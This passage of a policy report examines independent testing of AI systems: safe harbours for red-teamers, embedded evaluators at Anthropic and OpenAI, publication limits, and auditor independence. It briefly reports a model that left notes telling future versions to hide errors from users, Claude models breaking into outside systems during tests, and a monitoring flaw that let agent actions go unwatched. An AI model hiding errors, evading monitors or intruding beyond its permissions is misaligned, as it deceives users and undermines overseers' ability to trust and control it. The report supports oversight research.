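In return, testers would have to stay within the systems the developer had listed, avoid harming users or disrupting the service, and report flaws promptly, keeping the details confidential for an agreed period. A tester who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it and delete every copy. For example, someone who extracted one customer's address from the furniture chatbot could not collect 500 more to make the flaw look more serious.

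Neither promise gives testers full protection, because a company cannot waive the criminal law. In some countries, for example, creating certain kinds of images is illegal whatever the purpose. Only governments can protect testers from prosecution in such cases.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support in March 2024. The paper also compared the policies of seven companies at about that time:

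| Company | Protection for people who tested its model | Appeal against suspension |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and academic research on model safety, with unclear limits | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, with good faith judged by the company alone | No |
| Meta | Security and privacy research only, with good faith judged by the company alone | No |
| Cohere | Allowed attacks if testers reported harmful results at once, but made no explicit legal promise | No |
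| Google | None found | No |
| Inflection | None found | Yes |
| Midjourney | None found | Yes |

OpenAI added academic safety research to its policy after reading an early draft of the paper, so criticism can change these policies. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* still described none of the seven companies as offering comprehensive protection, though it relied on the same review.

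### What companies promise now

CyberScoop reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic have kept fairly tight control of outside testing. OpenAI chose members of its red-teaming network from applicants, commissioned the work and decided who got it. Some members took part for as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers could apply to a separate programme on safety and misuse. OpenAI also invites good-faith hackers to report security flaws, but that invitation does not by itself permit jailbreak attempts.

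In its disclosure policy, Anthropic said it supported researchers' right to publish and asked only to coordinate the timing. But the policy defined good-faith work as a search for a reportable security flaw, and allowed only the steps "minimally required" to show that the flaw might exist. That limit is sensible for someone who has found a way into a database, but it would be a poor rule for red-teaming, which depends on repeated attempts.

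OpenAI and Midjourney both changed their terms within a few months, so anyone planning to test a model from Google, Meta or xAI should read the current terms rather than rely on the 2024 comparison.

Researcher access programmes can make up for some of these gaps, especially when they include free credits. However, Longpre and colleagues had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI improved an applicant's chances, and said that applicants without connections might never get a reply.

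On 20 January, HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard commitment that companies can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service and support the researcher if a third party sues over authorised work. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for its customers, adds that a company cannot decide alone whether someone acted in good faith or withdraw protection afterwards. This improves on the Anthropic and Meta policies of 2024. However, if the company and the researcher disagree, the guide names no arbitrator and refers them to best practice, which is much less settled for AI than for ordinary software.

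The framework protects only tests of systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If the furniture shop adopted it and the software company did not, a tester who used the chatbot on the shop's website could still face a claim from the software company. Adopting the framework also doesn't change which systems are open to testing, so a company could display HackerOne's badge while excluding its main model.

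It is unclear how many companies have signed up. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for traditional security research by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Neither the announcement nor the guide names a company that has done so. The announcement lists Anthropic, General Motors and others as customers, but that does not mean they have adopted it. A tester can check whether a company has by looking for the badge on its HackerOne page.

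### Whether protection would shelter misuse

Developers have a serious reason to hesitate, because suspending accounts is one of their quickest defences against people who want help with malware or a weapon, and such people could claim to be researchers. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, reply that safety testing adds no risk because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. That goes too far, since a less capable criminal might need a protected account even if a hostile government may not. The longer paper is more cautious and says that the trade-off needs more empirical study.

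The good-faith conditions answer the objection well as it applies to the legal promise. Protection depends on what the tester did, and a court can examine that afterwards. A fraudster who uses a jailbreak to write phishing emails has still committed fraud, and would gain nothing by calling it research. A promise not to sue also does not require the developer to switch off any safeguard.

Protecting testers' accounts from suspension is riskier than giving them legal protection, because harm may occur before anyone has examined the tester's conduct. Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers register beforehand, giving their affiliation, subject, timetable and the identifying key for their account. If the system flags the account, staff can compare its activity with the registration. A researcher who registered to study hiring bias and then asked about nerve agents would stand out. But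 registration is less useful for open-ended red-teaming, in which good testers often investigate things they hadn't planned to, and it can't stop someone from misusing a stolen key.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that universities or nonprofits approve researchers on developers' behalf and take responsibility if those researchers misuse their access. The University of Michigan has played a similar role in research on Meta's social media data. The proposal would reduce favouritism in who gets access, as long as developers didn't choose only friendly institutions. But it might make universities cautious about approving controversial work, since they would share the blame if it went wrong.

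Independent review of suspensions would come last, with a suggested limit of 30 days. That leaves little time for a careful review, yet the model being tested may have changed by the end of it. Restoring the account at once would give a real attacker more time. A reasonable compromise would be to restore access during the appeal for everything except the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons. Developers could also publish how many researchers they suspend, how many appeal and how many turn out to be malicious, since neither side can show how large the risk is without those figures.

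### Who is left out

The two safe harbours treat hobbyists differently. Legal protection depends on conduct, so in principle a teenager who follows the rules is as well protected as a professor. The technical safe harbour, as Longpre and colleagues sketch it, depends largely on credentials. One test for keeping a flagged account is whether it belongs to a recognised academic or research institution, and a developer may suspend anyone who has not registered.

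Few hobbyists could meet those conditions, because they usually have no institution to vouch for them and no timetable to submit. Some might fail even the conduct test. HackerOne's definition of good-faith security research requires people to use what they learn primarily to promote security or safety, and someone who posts a ridiculous answer to amuse friends may struggle to show that this was their purpose.

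Registering with the developer is a problem for journalists and campaign groups because it reveals which accounts they are using for tests. When researchers posed as children to test ChatGPT, the result was useful because OpenAI did not know which accounts were theirs. An independent body could hold the registrations instead and disclose one only if the developer suspended the account.

Small groups outside rich countries could also lose out if the list of approved institutions favours well-known ones. Longpre and colleagues partly anticipate this, since their examples of trusted organisations include Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, and they want major international universities on the list.

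Hobbyists can instead enter contests, or download an open model and attack it on their own computers, where there is no account to lose. But neither lets them test the latest closed product on the day millions of people start to use it. A developer could accept a record of responsible reports in place of an institutional affiliation, perhaps after the tester has handled a few small findings well. The developer would have to check identities, which some hobbyists would refuse, but a hobbyist with a good record would no longer need a university's approval.

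Developers may not offer outside testers legal protection unprompted. Several told Klyman and colleagues that they would not change their policies until the government compelled them to. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, then before Congress, included a safe harbour for research on social media, but its wording probably excluded the main AI platforms.

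## Access for evaluators who work inside a developer

A promise not to sue or suspend outside testers protects what they can already do with an ordinary account, which shows only the chatbot's answers. To find out why the chatbot gives those answers, or whether the developer would notice a failure, testers need material that only the developer holds. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let a few outsiders see some of this material as embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access to its internal systems, records or staff.

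### What each kind of access can establish

In their January 2026 paper on outside evaluation, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed three levels of access. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information about the model, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. The labels make it easier to compare two tests, but each level covers several kinds of material. A tester who can get only some of that material needs to know what each kind is useful for.

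Outputs alone can prove that a flaw exists. If the furniture shop's chatbot gives out a stranger's address, a tester knows it has failed without inspecting its training data. But if it refuses 500 times in a row, the model may have learned to refuse, or a filter may be blocking every answer that contains a postcode. Testing a version without safeguards helps to separate these explanations. If that version gives out addresses freely, the tester knows that customers' privacy depends on the filter.

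Reasoning traces are the notes a model writes while it works out an answer. When the chatbot grants a late refund, its trace may suggest that it misread the date, or that it recognised the request as late but approved it to please the customer. These faults need different fixes. A trace may also include a note that the conversation could be a test. However, things missing from the trace can also influence the model, so a trace with no sign of a problem is only weak evidence of good behaviour.

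Checkpoints help evaluators work out when a problem began. If the March checkpoint refused late refunds and the April one granted them, training between the two probably caused the change. Evaluators may then find the cause in the training data and the records of what the developer rewarded. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.6 Sol began, during training, to leave instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from the user. Someone testing the finished model might have caught it hiding an error, but would have struggled to find out when the habit began.

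With access to the model's internals, testers can calculate which inputs are likely to make it fail instead of relying on trial and error. They can also look for signs that the model contains information that doesn't appear in its outputs, although methods for interpreting those signs are still developing. Monitoring records show what the model has done in real use and which alarms it set off. Testers need these records to check any claim about the past, such as a developer's statement that no agent has tried to get round its controls. Staff can explain what the records mean, and may know about problems that nobody wrote down.

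Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to inspect and retrain the model. They also called for "outside-the-box" access to materials such as code, documentation, data and the developer's own test results. Their argument matters most when testers find nothing, because extra access raises *d*, the chance that a search would have caught a serious flaw. Deeper access can also reveal failures that no customer could produce, for example in a retrained copy of the model, so testers should say which version failed.

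### The security problem

Each of these materials is also worth stealing. An evaluator could take trade secrets to a rival, and a thief who obtained a version without safeguards could use it to do harm. Casper and colleagues thought technical, physical and legal precautions could keep the risk small. Working on the developer's premises is one such precaution. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that embedding evaluators allows deeper access under stronger security controls, because sensitive material never has to leave the building.

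From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to work inside OpenAI and test the system that monitors its own agents. Both had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which "never left the premises", according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes.

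The precautions seem to have left the researchers free enough to do useful work, but the restrictions on publication were a bigger problem for the public. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while everyone else got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had removed. Readers could learn that OpenAI's monitoring had been faulty, but they had little basis for judging how serious the faults were or whether the repairs worked.

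### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI laboratories, and Anthropic pledged to do so. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, which would let them observe training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would follow, and promised "employee-like access".

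Those words leave a lot open, since a new recruit and a head of research are both employees. Six days later more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which set out five conditions:

1. **Independence.** No developer should own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings. The evaluator should have full editorial control and disclose its conflicts of interest.
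2. **Different viewpoints.** A developer should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them say publicly where they disagree.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. The developer should have limited time to request redactions, and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.
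4. **Protection from retaliation.** A developer should not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should be confident of keeping their funding if they reach them.
5. **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments can see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and should be able to talk to relevant staff one to one.

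Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff were among the signatories, though all signed in a personal capacity. Both organisations stood to gain from better access. But the conditions would also require evaluators to give up other significant business with the companies they assess.

The Forum's letter cites its AEF-1 standard as an example of terms that could make such conditions more uniform. METR, SecureBio and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce were early adopters. The standard gives evaluators a common way to record the conditions they worked under, so readers can more easily notice a missing permission or a short deadline. It cannot make a developer provide anything.

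On 21 September, Charnock, Williams and colleagues, including Casper, recommended continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Continuity matters because a developer may train a new model, or change how it monitors an old one, as soon as a short visit ends.

The next day OpenAI published its own terms. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these consisted of four areas for assessment and seven principles, including one that the company should have time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A short delay protects users if the report would help an attacker. There is less reason to delay a finding that the company misled its board or ignored a warning, because publishing it would not expose a technical weakness.

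### What Anthropic put in place

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, but that Anthropic became more flexible during the talks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic was encouraging its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks.

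Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can insist on narrowly defined redactions, but METR can say publicly that it thinks a redaction is unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Press accounts differ on how customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture are protected. CNA says they are off limits to METR, while UA.News says Anthropic can have them removed from reports. If METR cannot see the architecture, it may be unable to answer some questions about why a model behaves as it does.

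METR was the only evaluator with terms this generous. SecureBio was reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needed the company's permission to publish. Anthropic said that after the review it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. It was also developing an intermediate arrangement, in which evaluators would get more information than SecureBio and could publish without permission, subject to redactions that they could dispute in public.

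The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, so the choice is hard to reconcile with the Forum's condition on independence. Faculty's assignment includes adversarial testing, which it may do very well, but the fact that Faculty and METR both work inside Anthropic does not make their reports equally independent.

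Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thought the comparison counted against Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and procedures developed over decades. He predicted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. John Strand, who owns a security firm, called Anthropic's announcement the best news he had seen all week.

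Krell is right about the workload, which was also too much for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. But six people can be useful without reading everything. They can pick a few of the company's claims, with no warning, and trace each one to the original records. A bank inspector also has a regulator's legal powers, while METR depends on an agreement with the company it inspects.

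By early November METR had published two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings, dated 20 October, and one on automated research and development, dated 5 November. The first came out five days after Anthropic announced the new arrangement, so much of the work probably predated it. In both, METR assessed Anthropic's account of itself, which is a narrower task than choosing its own questions and investigating them from inside the company. METR was also investigating the incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests.

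METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR tried to mark where its own conclusions depended on unpublished evidence. This is good practice, but outsiders still cannot check those conclusions, and giving evaluators better access would not change that.

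### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's announcement that evaluators would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, checkpoints and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needed. OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that developers had signed in September.

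Apollo's and Transluce's terms are the most detailed. Apollo's team will assess whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description, which lists four claims for Apollo to check: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. An evaluator without inside access could examine only the second claim well.

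Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff will judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without achieving the task's purpose. A second, fuller assessment should follow in early 2027. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Transluce also plans to study how OpenAI uses its test results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

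The table sets out the terms in these accounts. A dash marks a term that they do not give.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
| Team | Six people | — | Staff whom OpenAI must approve | Specialists in model internals |
| Materials | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data, reasoning traces and monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model; reasoning traces; selected tests; past transcripts; safety documents | Internal models and systems, with Goodfire's own tools |
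| Contact with staff | Employees selected by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | — | — | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Control of redactions | OpenAI can request them for confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | — | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information | — |
| Limits on publication | Information from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | — | No results about internal-only models | Will publish some findings |
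| Route for disputes | — | — | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and a board committee; Transluce can also go to the committee directly | — |

The rule on staff conversations is unusual. Suppose the furniture chatbot's developer had hired Apollo on these terms, and an engineer told the evaluators that managers had ignored a warning about leaked addresses. Apollo could not publish this unless the company formally confirmed it or Apollo established it some other way. The rule protects the company from rumours and honest mistakes, but managers who ignored a warning are unlikely to confirm it, and there may be no other evidence. Apollo could still report that the company had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

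The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models may matter more. Nobody outside OpenAI can otherwise test those models, so an embedded team can add the most there. OpenAI has some reason for the ban, because a detailed report could reveal what it is developing. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That may lead to fixes, but it gives the public no independent evidence about models that OpenAI's staff already use.

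Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI will decide on each request. The final report will list what Transluce asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected the conclusions. It will also document the working conditions using AEF-1. The six-week pilot starts in early December, so the report is unlikely to appear before mid-January 2027.

METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this access was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. METR and OpenAI were still discussing a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring when the pilots were announced.

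Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Its researchers will help OpenAI watch training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and correct it. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that helps to train a model shouldn't be the one to judge whether the training went well.

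### Whether this is employee-like access

Many AI safety researchers thought that the pilots fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

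Von Arx considered those conversations important because employees "help you find your blind spots". An evaluator can ask for a document only if somebody has mentioned that it exists. An employee with doubts about a model is also less likely to approach the evaluators if the company will hear about it first.

OpenAI replied that there were no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

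Both descriptions can be true, but the access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce says so itself, though it had every reason to describe the deal generously. The lack of a standard explains some of the caution, but the Forum had published five conditions two months earlier, and Anthropic had announced broader terms for METR in October. OpenAI did better on the Forum's call for several organisations with different expertise. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise, which seems fair.

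How the two developers compare also depends on the evaluator. METR has broader rights at Anthropic than any of the four organisations appears to have at OpenAI. But SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish, while Transluce has editorial control of its report on OpenAI apart from the redactions and the ban on internal-only models.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Rules about who may talk to evaluators were already a serious matter at OpenAI. Around the start of October, it dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

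Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, he wrote that the company had told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied sharing any.

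OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information. Its statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, describes a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had discussed in their open letter. The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

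The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, and the researchers may not know the full case against them. Someone whose job is to help outside investigators could also share too much in good faith, especially if the limits were unclear. An independent reviewer could examine the evidence and publish a finding on whether the rules were clear and whether the researchers broke them, without revealing the information.

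Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but six weeks later it named METR as one of its four evaluators. They also feared that colleagues would become afraid to speak, which could happen even if OpenAI acted properly. An engineer who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same, so the safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible.

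A developer could reduce this fear by writing down what staff may share with evaluators and promising not to punish good-faith mistakes. OpenAI said it would remain extremely forgiving of such mistakes. The Forum's letter covers retaliation against evaluators but not against the employees who help them.

### What closeness does to independence

Evaluators who work inside a company depend on it in ways that a newspaper with an ordinary account does not. OpenAI chose its four organisations, decides which extra requests to grant and can decline to invite any of them back. This dependence can influence evaluators even if nobody threatens them. In the Hugging Face investigation, concern about future access affected METR's judgement after only six days on site.

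Six people who spend four months in the same offices will also pick up the company's vocabulary and its sense of what is normal. They may come to trust a monitoring system because they like the engineers who built it. But evaluators who understand the system are also less likely to raise false alarms. Rotating the evaluators would help keep a fresh view, but each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

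Restrictions on publication create a different problem, because they can waste much of what access has gained. With *d* as before, let *s* be the chance that a flaw the testers find is missing from the public report, whether because of a redaction, a confidentiality rule or cautious wording. The chance that the public learns of the flaw is then

*d*(1 − *s*).

Suppose a newsroom with an ordinary account would find a flaw, if it existed, 40 per cent of the time and would always publish it. Embedded evaluators would find it 90 per cent of the time, but only half of their findings would reach the public. The public would then learn of the flaw 45 per cent of the time from the embedded team, compared with 40 per cent from the newsroom. If the flaw had a 50 per cent chance of existing beforehand, a public report that mentioned no flaw would lower that probability to about 38 per cent if it came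 from the newsroom and 35 per cent if it came from the embedded team. If the embedded team could publish everything, the figure would be about 9 per cent.

These numbers are invented, but they show why developers and the public can reasonably value the same evaluation differently. The developer sees all the findings and can fix the flaws, which also benefits its users. Readers who see only the public report may learn little more than they would from a much weaker test.

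It matters a great deal whether evaluators can report that the developer removed evidence and that this affected a conclusion, because readers will then know to treat the report with caution. Apollo and Transluce have that right at OpenAI, and METR has it at Anthropic. METR and Redwood did not have it during the summer pilot. A general notice that the company made some redactions is much less useful, because nearly every report of this kind will need one.

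The Forum's signatories and Transluce both describe embedded evaluation as an addition to other outside scrutiny. Testers with ordinary accounts remain necessary, partly because developers can't choose them and they don't depend on access to the building, which a developer could end. They can also check some of an embedded team's conclusions once the model is on sale. If the evaluators inside the software company reported that the furniture chatbot never gives out addresses, a consumer magazine could open an account and ask it for one.

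## Who pays the outside tester, and how payment affects findings

Evaluators need money as well as access, and the developer they are testing is often the easiest place to get both. The company that built the furniture chatbot wants a report to show the shop, so it chooses a security firm, agrees a fee and later decides whether to hire the firm again. Somebody has to pay for the test, and it isn't wrong for the developer to do so, but the firm then has to report honestly on its own customer.

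Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron, which it audited while also earning millions from it in consulting fees. They fear that AI evaluators will face similar financial pressure, since many are small enough to become dependent on one developer's contracts. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC (2026) an evaluator's worry about publishing an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?"

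### The price of an honest report

Suppose the security firm discovers that the chatbot gives out customers' addresses. It can report this plainly, or it can shade the report by calling the leak a minor issue. Let *f* be the fall in its chance of being hired again if it reports plainly, and *V* the value of the next contract. Let *c* be the chance that somebody catches the firm if it shades the report, and *L* the loss it would then suffer. On money alone, honesty pays only if

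*cL* > *fV*.

In an invented example, the firm's next contract is worth £200,000, and reporting the leak plainly would cut the chance of renewal from 90 to 50 per cent. A plain report would then cost the firm £80,000 on average. If the firm played down the leak, it would have a 5 per cent chance of being caught and losing £1 million, an average cost of £50,000. It would therefore be £30,000 better off playing down the leak. Reporting plainly would be more profitable if the chance of being caught rose above 8 per cent, or if the next contract were worth less than £125,000.

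Many testers would report the leak anyway, out of conscience and pride in their work. But those who don't report it may be hard to catch, because a firm that stops searching once it begins to suspect a leak leaves much less evidence in its records than one that finds a leak and hides it.

A tester caught being lenient may also lose less than expected. The public wants strict testers, but developers do the hiring, and a reputation for leniency might attract as many clients as it drives away. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on large AI laboratories for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour.

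### How honest people drift

This model assumes that testers know when they are biasing a report. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that auditors often don't. Under the paper's theory of "moral seduction", the client asks for a small judgement in its favour that the rules arguably allow, so the auditor rarely faces a plain choice between the truth and a large fee. Because the auditor would like to agree, they readily accept evidence for the judgement and examine evidence against it more critically. A year later, objecting to the same accounting treatment would mean admitting a mistake, and a slightly bigger favour seems reasonable, so the accounts can become misleading without anyone deciding to mislead.

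A red-teamer's standards could drift in the same way. In the first year, the software company asks the tester to rate a leaked postcode as low severity, which is defensible. In the second year, it points out that a street name is hardly worse than a postcode. By the fourth year, the chatbot is giving out full addresses, and the report lists this as a known minor issue.

The theory rests largely on psychological research, because audit files don't show what an auditor was thinking. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment in which people read the same file about a road accident and guessed what a judge had awarded. Those playing the injured party guessed higher than those playing the defendant, even though accurate guesses earned a bonus. The gap was much smaller among people who learned their role only after reading the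 file.

If Moore and colleagues are right, threatening testers with punishment will do less than the model suggests, because people who believe they are honest don't expect to be caught. Removing their reason to please the client should help more. The accident experiment also suggests an easy precaution, which is to have graders label a chatbot's answers before they learn whose chatbot it is.

### The experiment in Gujarat

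Some of the best evidence on changing who chooses and pays an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state required many polluting plants to have a private firm audit them each year, measuring their air and water pollution and reporting to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Some safeguards already existed, including a limit on how many consecutive years a firm could audit the same plant.

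Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment with the regulator in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half at random for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
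2. A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee, so a plant could neither bargain over the price nor withhold payment.
3. Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the re-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. According to the re-checks, the true figure was 59 per cent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

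Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to more honest auditors being assigned to one group of plants by chance.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the others, a modest fall relative to the variation between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

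The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not say exactly how much each one contributed. In the model, random assignment and central payment reduced *f*, because a plant could no longer drop an auditor for an unfavourable report, and the re-checks raised *c*. The old system also provides evidence against relying on rotation alone, because auditors filed false reports despite the limit on consecutive years.

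### How far the lesson applies to AI

Anyone organising AI tests could copy the way the experiment chose and paid auditors. A fund could pay a fixed fee, whatever the findings, to a red team that the developer had not picked. A second team could repeat a random sample of the first team's work.

The re-checks would be much less conclusive, however, because few harms from AI have a true value that an instrument can measure, as pollution does. Two competent engineers who measure the same chimney in the same week should get similar numbers, but two competent red teams may find different flaws in the same chatbot without either being dishonest. They may even disagree about whether an answer about fixing a wardrobe to the wall is harmful.

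Some parts of a red-team exercise can still be checked against a right answer. A second team can rerun a reported attack or regrade a sample of conversations. Planted flaws would also show how hard the testers looked, although testers who are good at finding planted flaws may be poor at finding kinds that nobody has thought of.

The accuracy bonus would be the riskiest feature to copy. If testers earned more when a second team agreed with them, they might leave out unusual findings that the second team could miss. Unusual readings in Gujarat were often a sign of bad measurement, but unusual findings in red-teaming may be the most valuable ones.

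Random assignment also works best with many interchangeable auditors. There are few leading AI developers, and evaluators specialise, so a lottery might send a team of biologists to test a model for deception. Organisers could draw lots within each speciality, but some specialities may have only one or two qualified teams. Random assignment is better suited to ordinary products such as customer-service chatbots. Hundreds of companies sell them, many security firms could test them, and it is fairly easy to agree that a chatbot should not give a stranger's address to a customer.

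Finally, the plants had a regulator that could punish them. More accurate reports might have changed little if nobody with that power had read them. Most AI evaluators report to the developer or the public rather than to such a regulator.

### Where evaluators get their money

In 2026, evaluators get their funding from a mixture of donations, fees, free computing and investors' money. METR has the strictest payment policy among the better-known groups. METR says its income comes from donations by foundations and individuals, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. It accepts free use of AI companies' models but no other payment from them, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

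METR's income has grown quickly. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC. The two figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. For example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a single initiative, more than METR's total contributions that year. Still, METR can afford to turn down a developer's fee.

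Funding has not solved METR's shortage of staff. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees and that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers. In a forum post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, she explained that METR needs people who might otherwise work at the leading laboratories, so it has to compete with those laboratories for staff. An evaluator that refuses developers' money therefore still has to contend with the salaries that developers pay.

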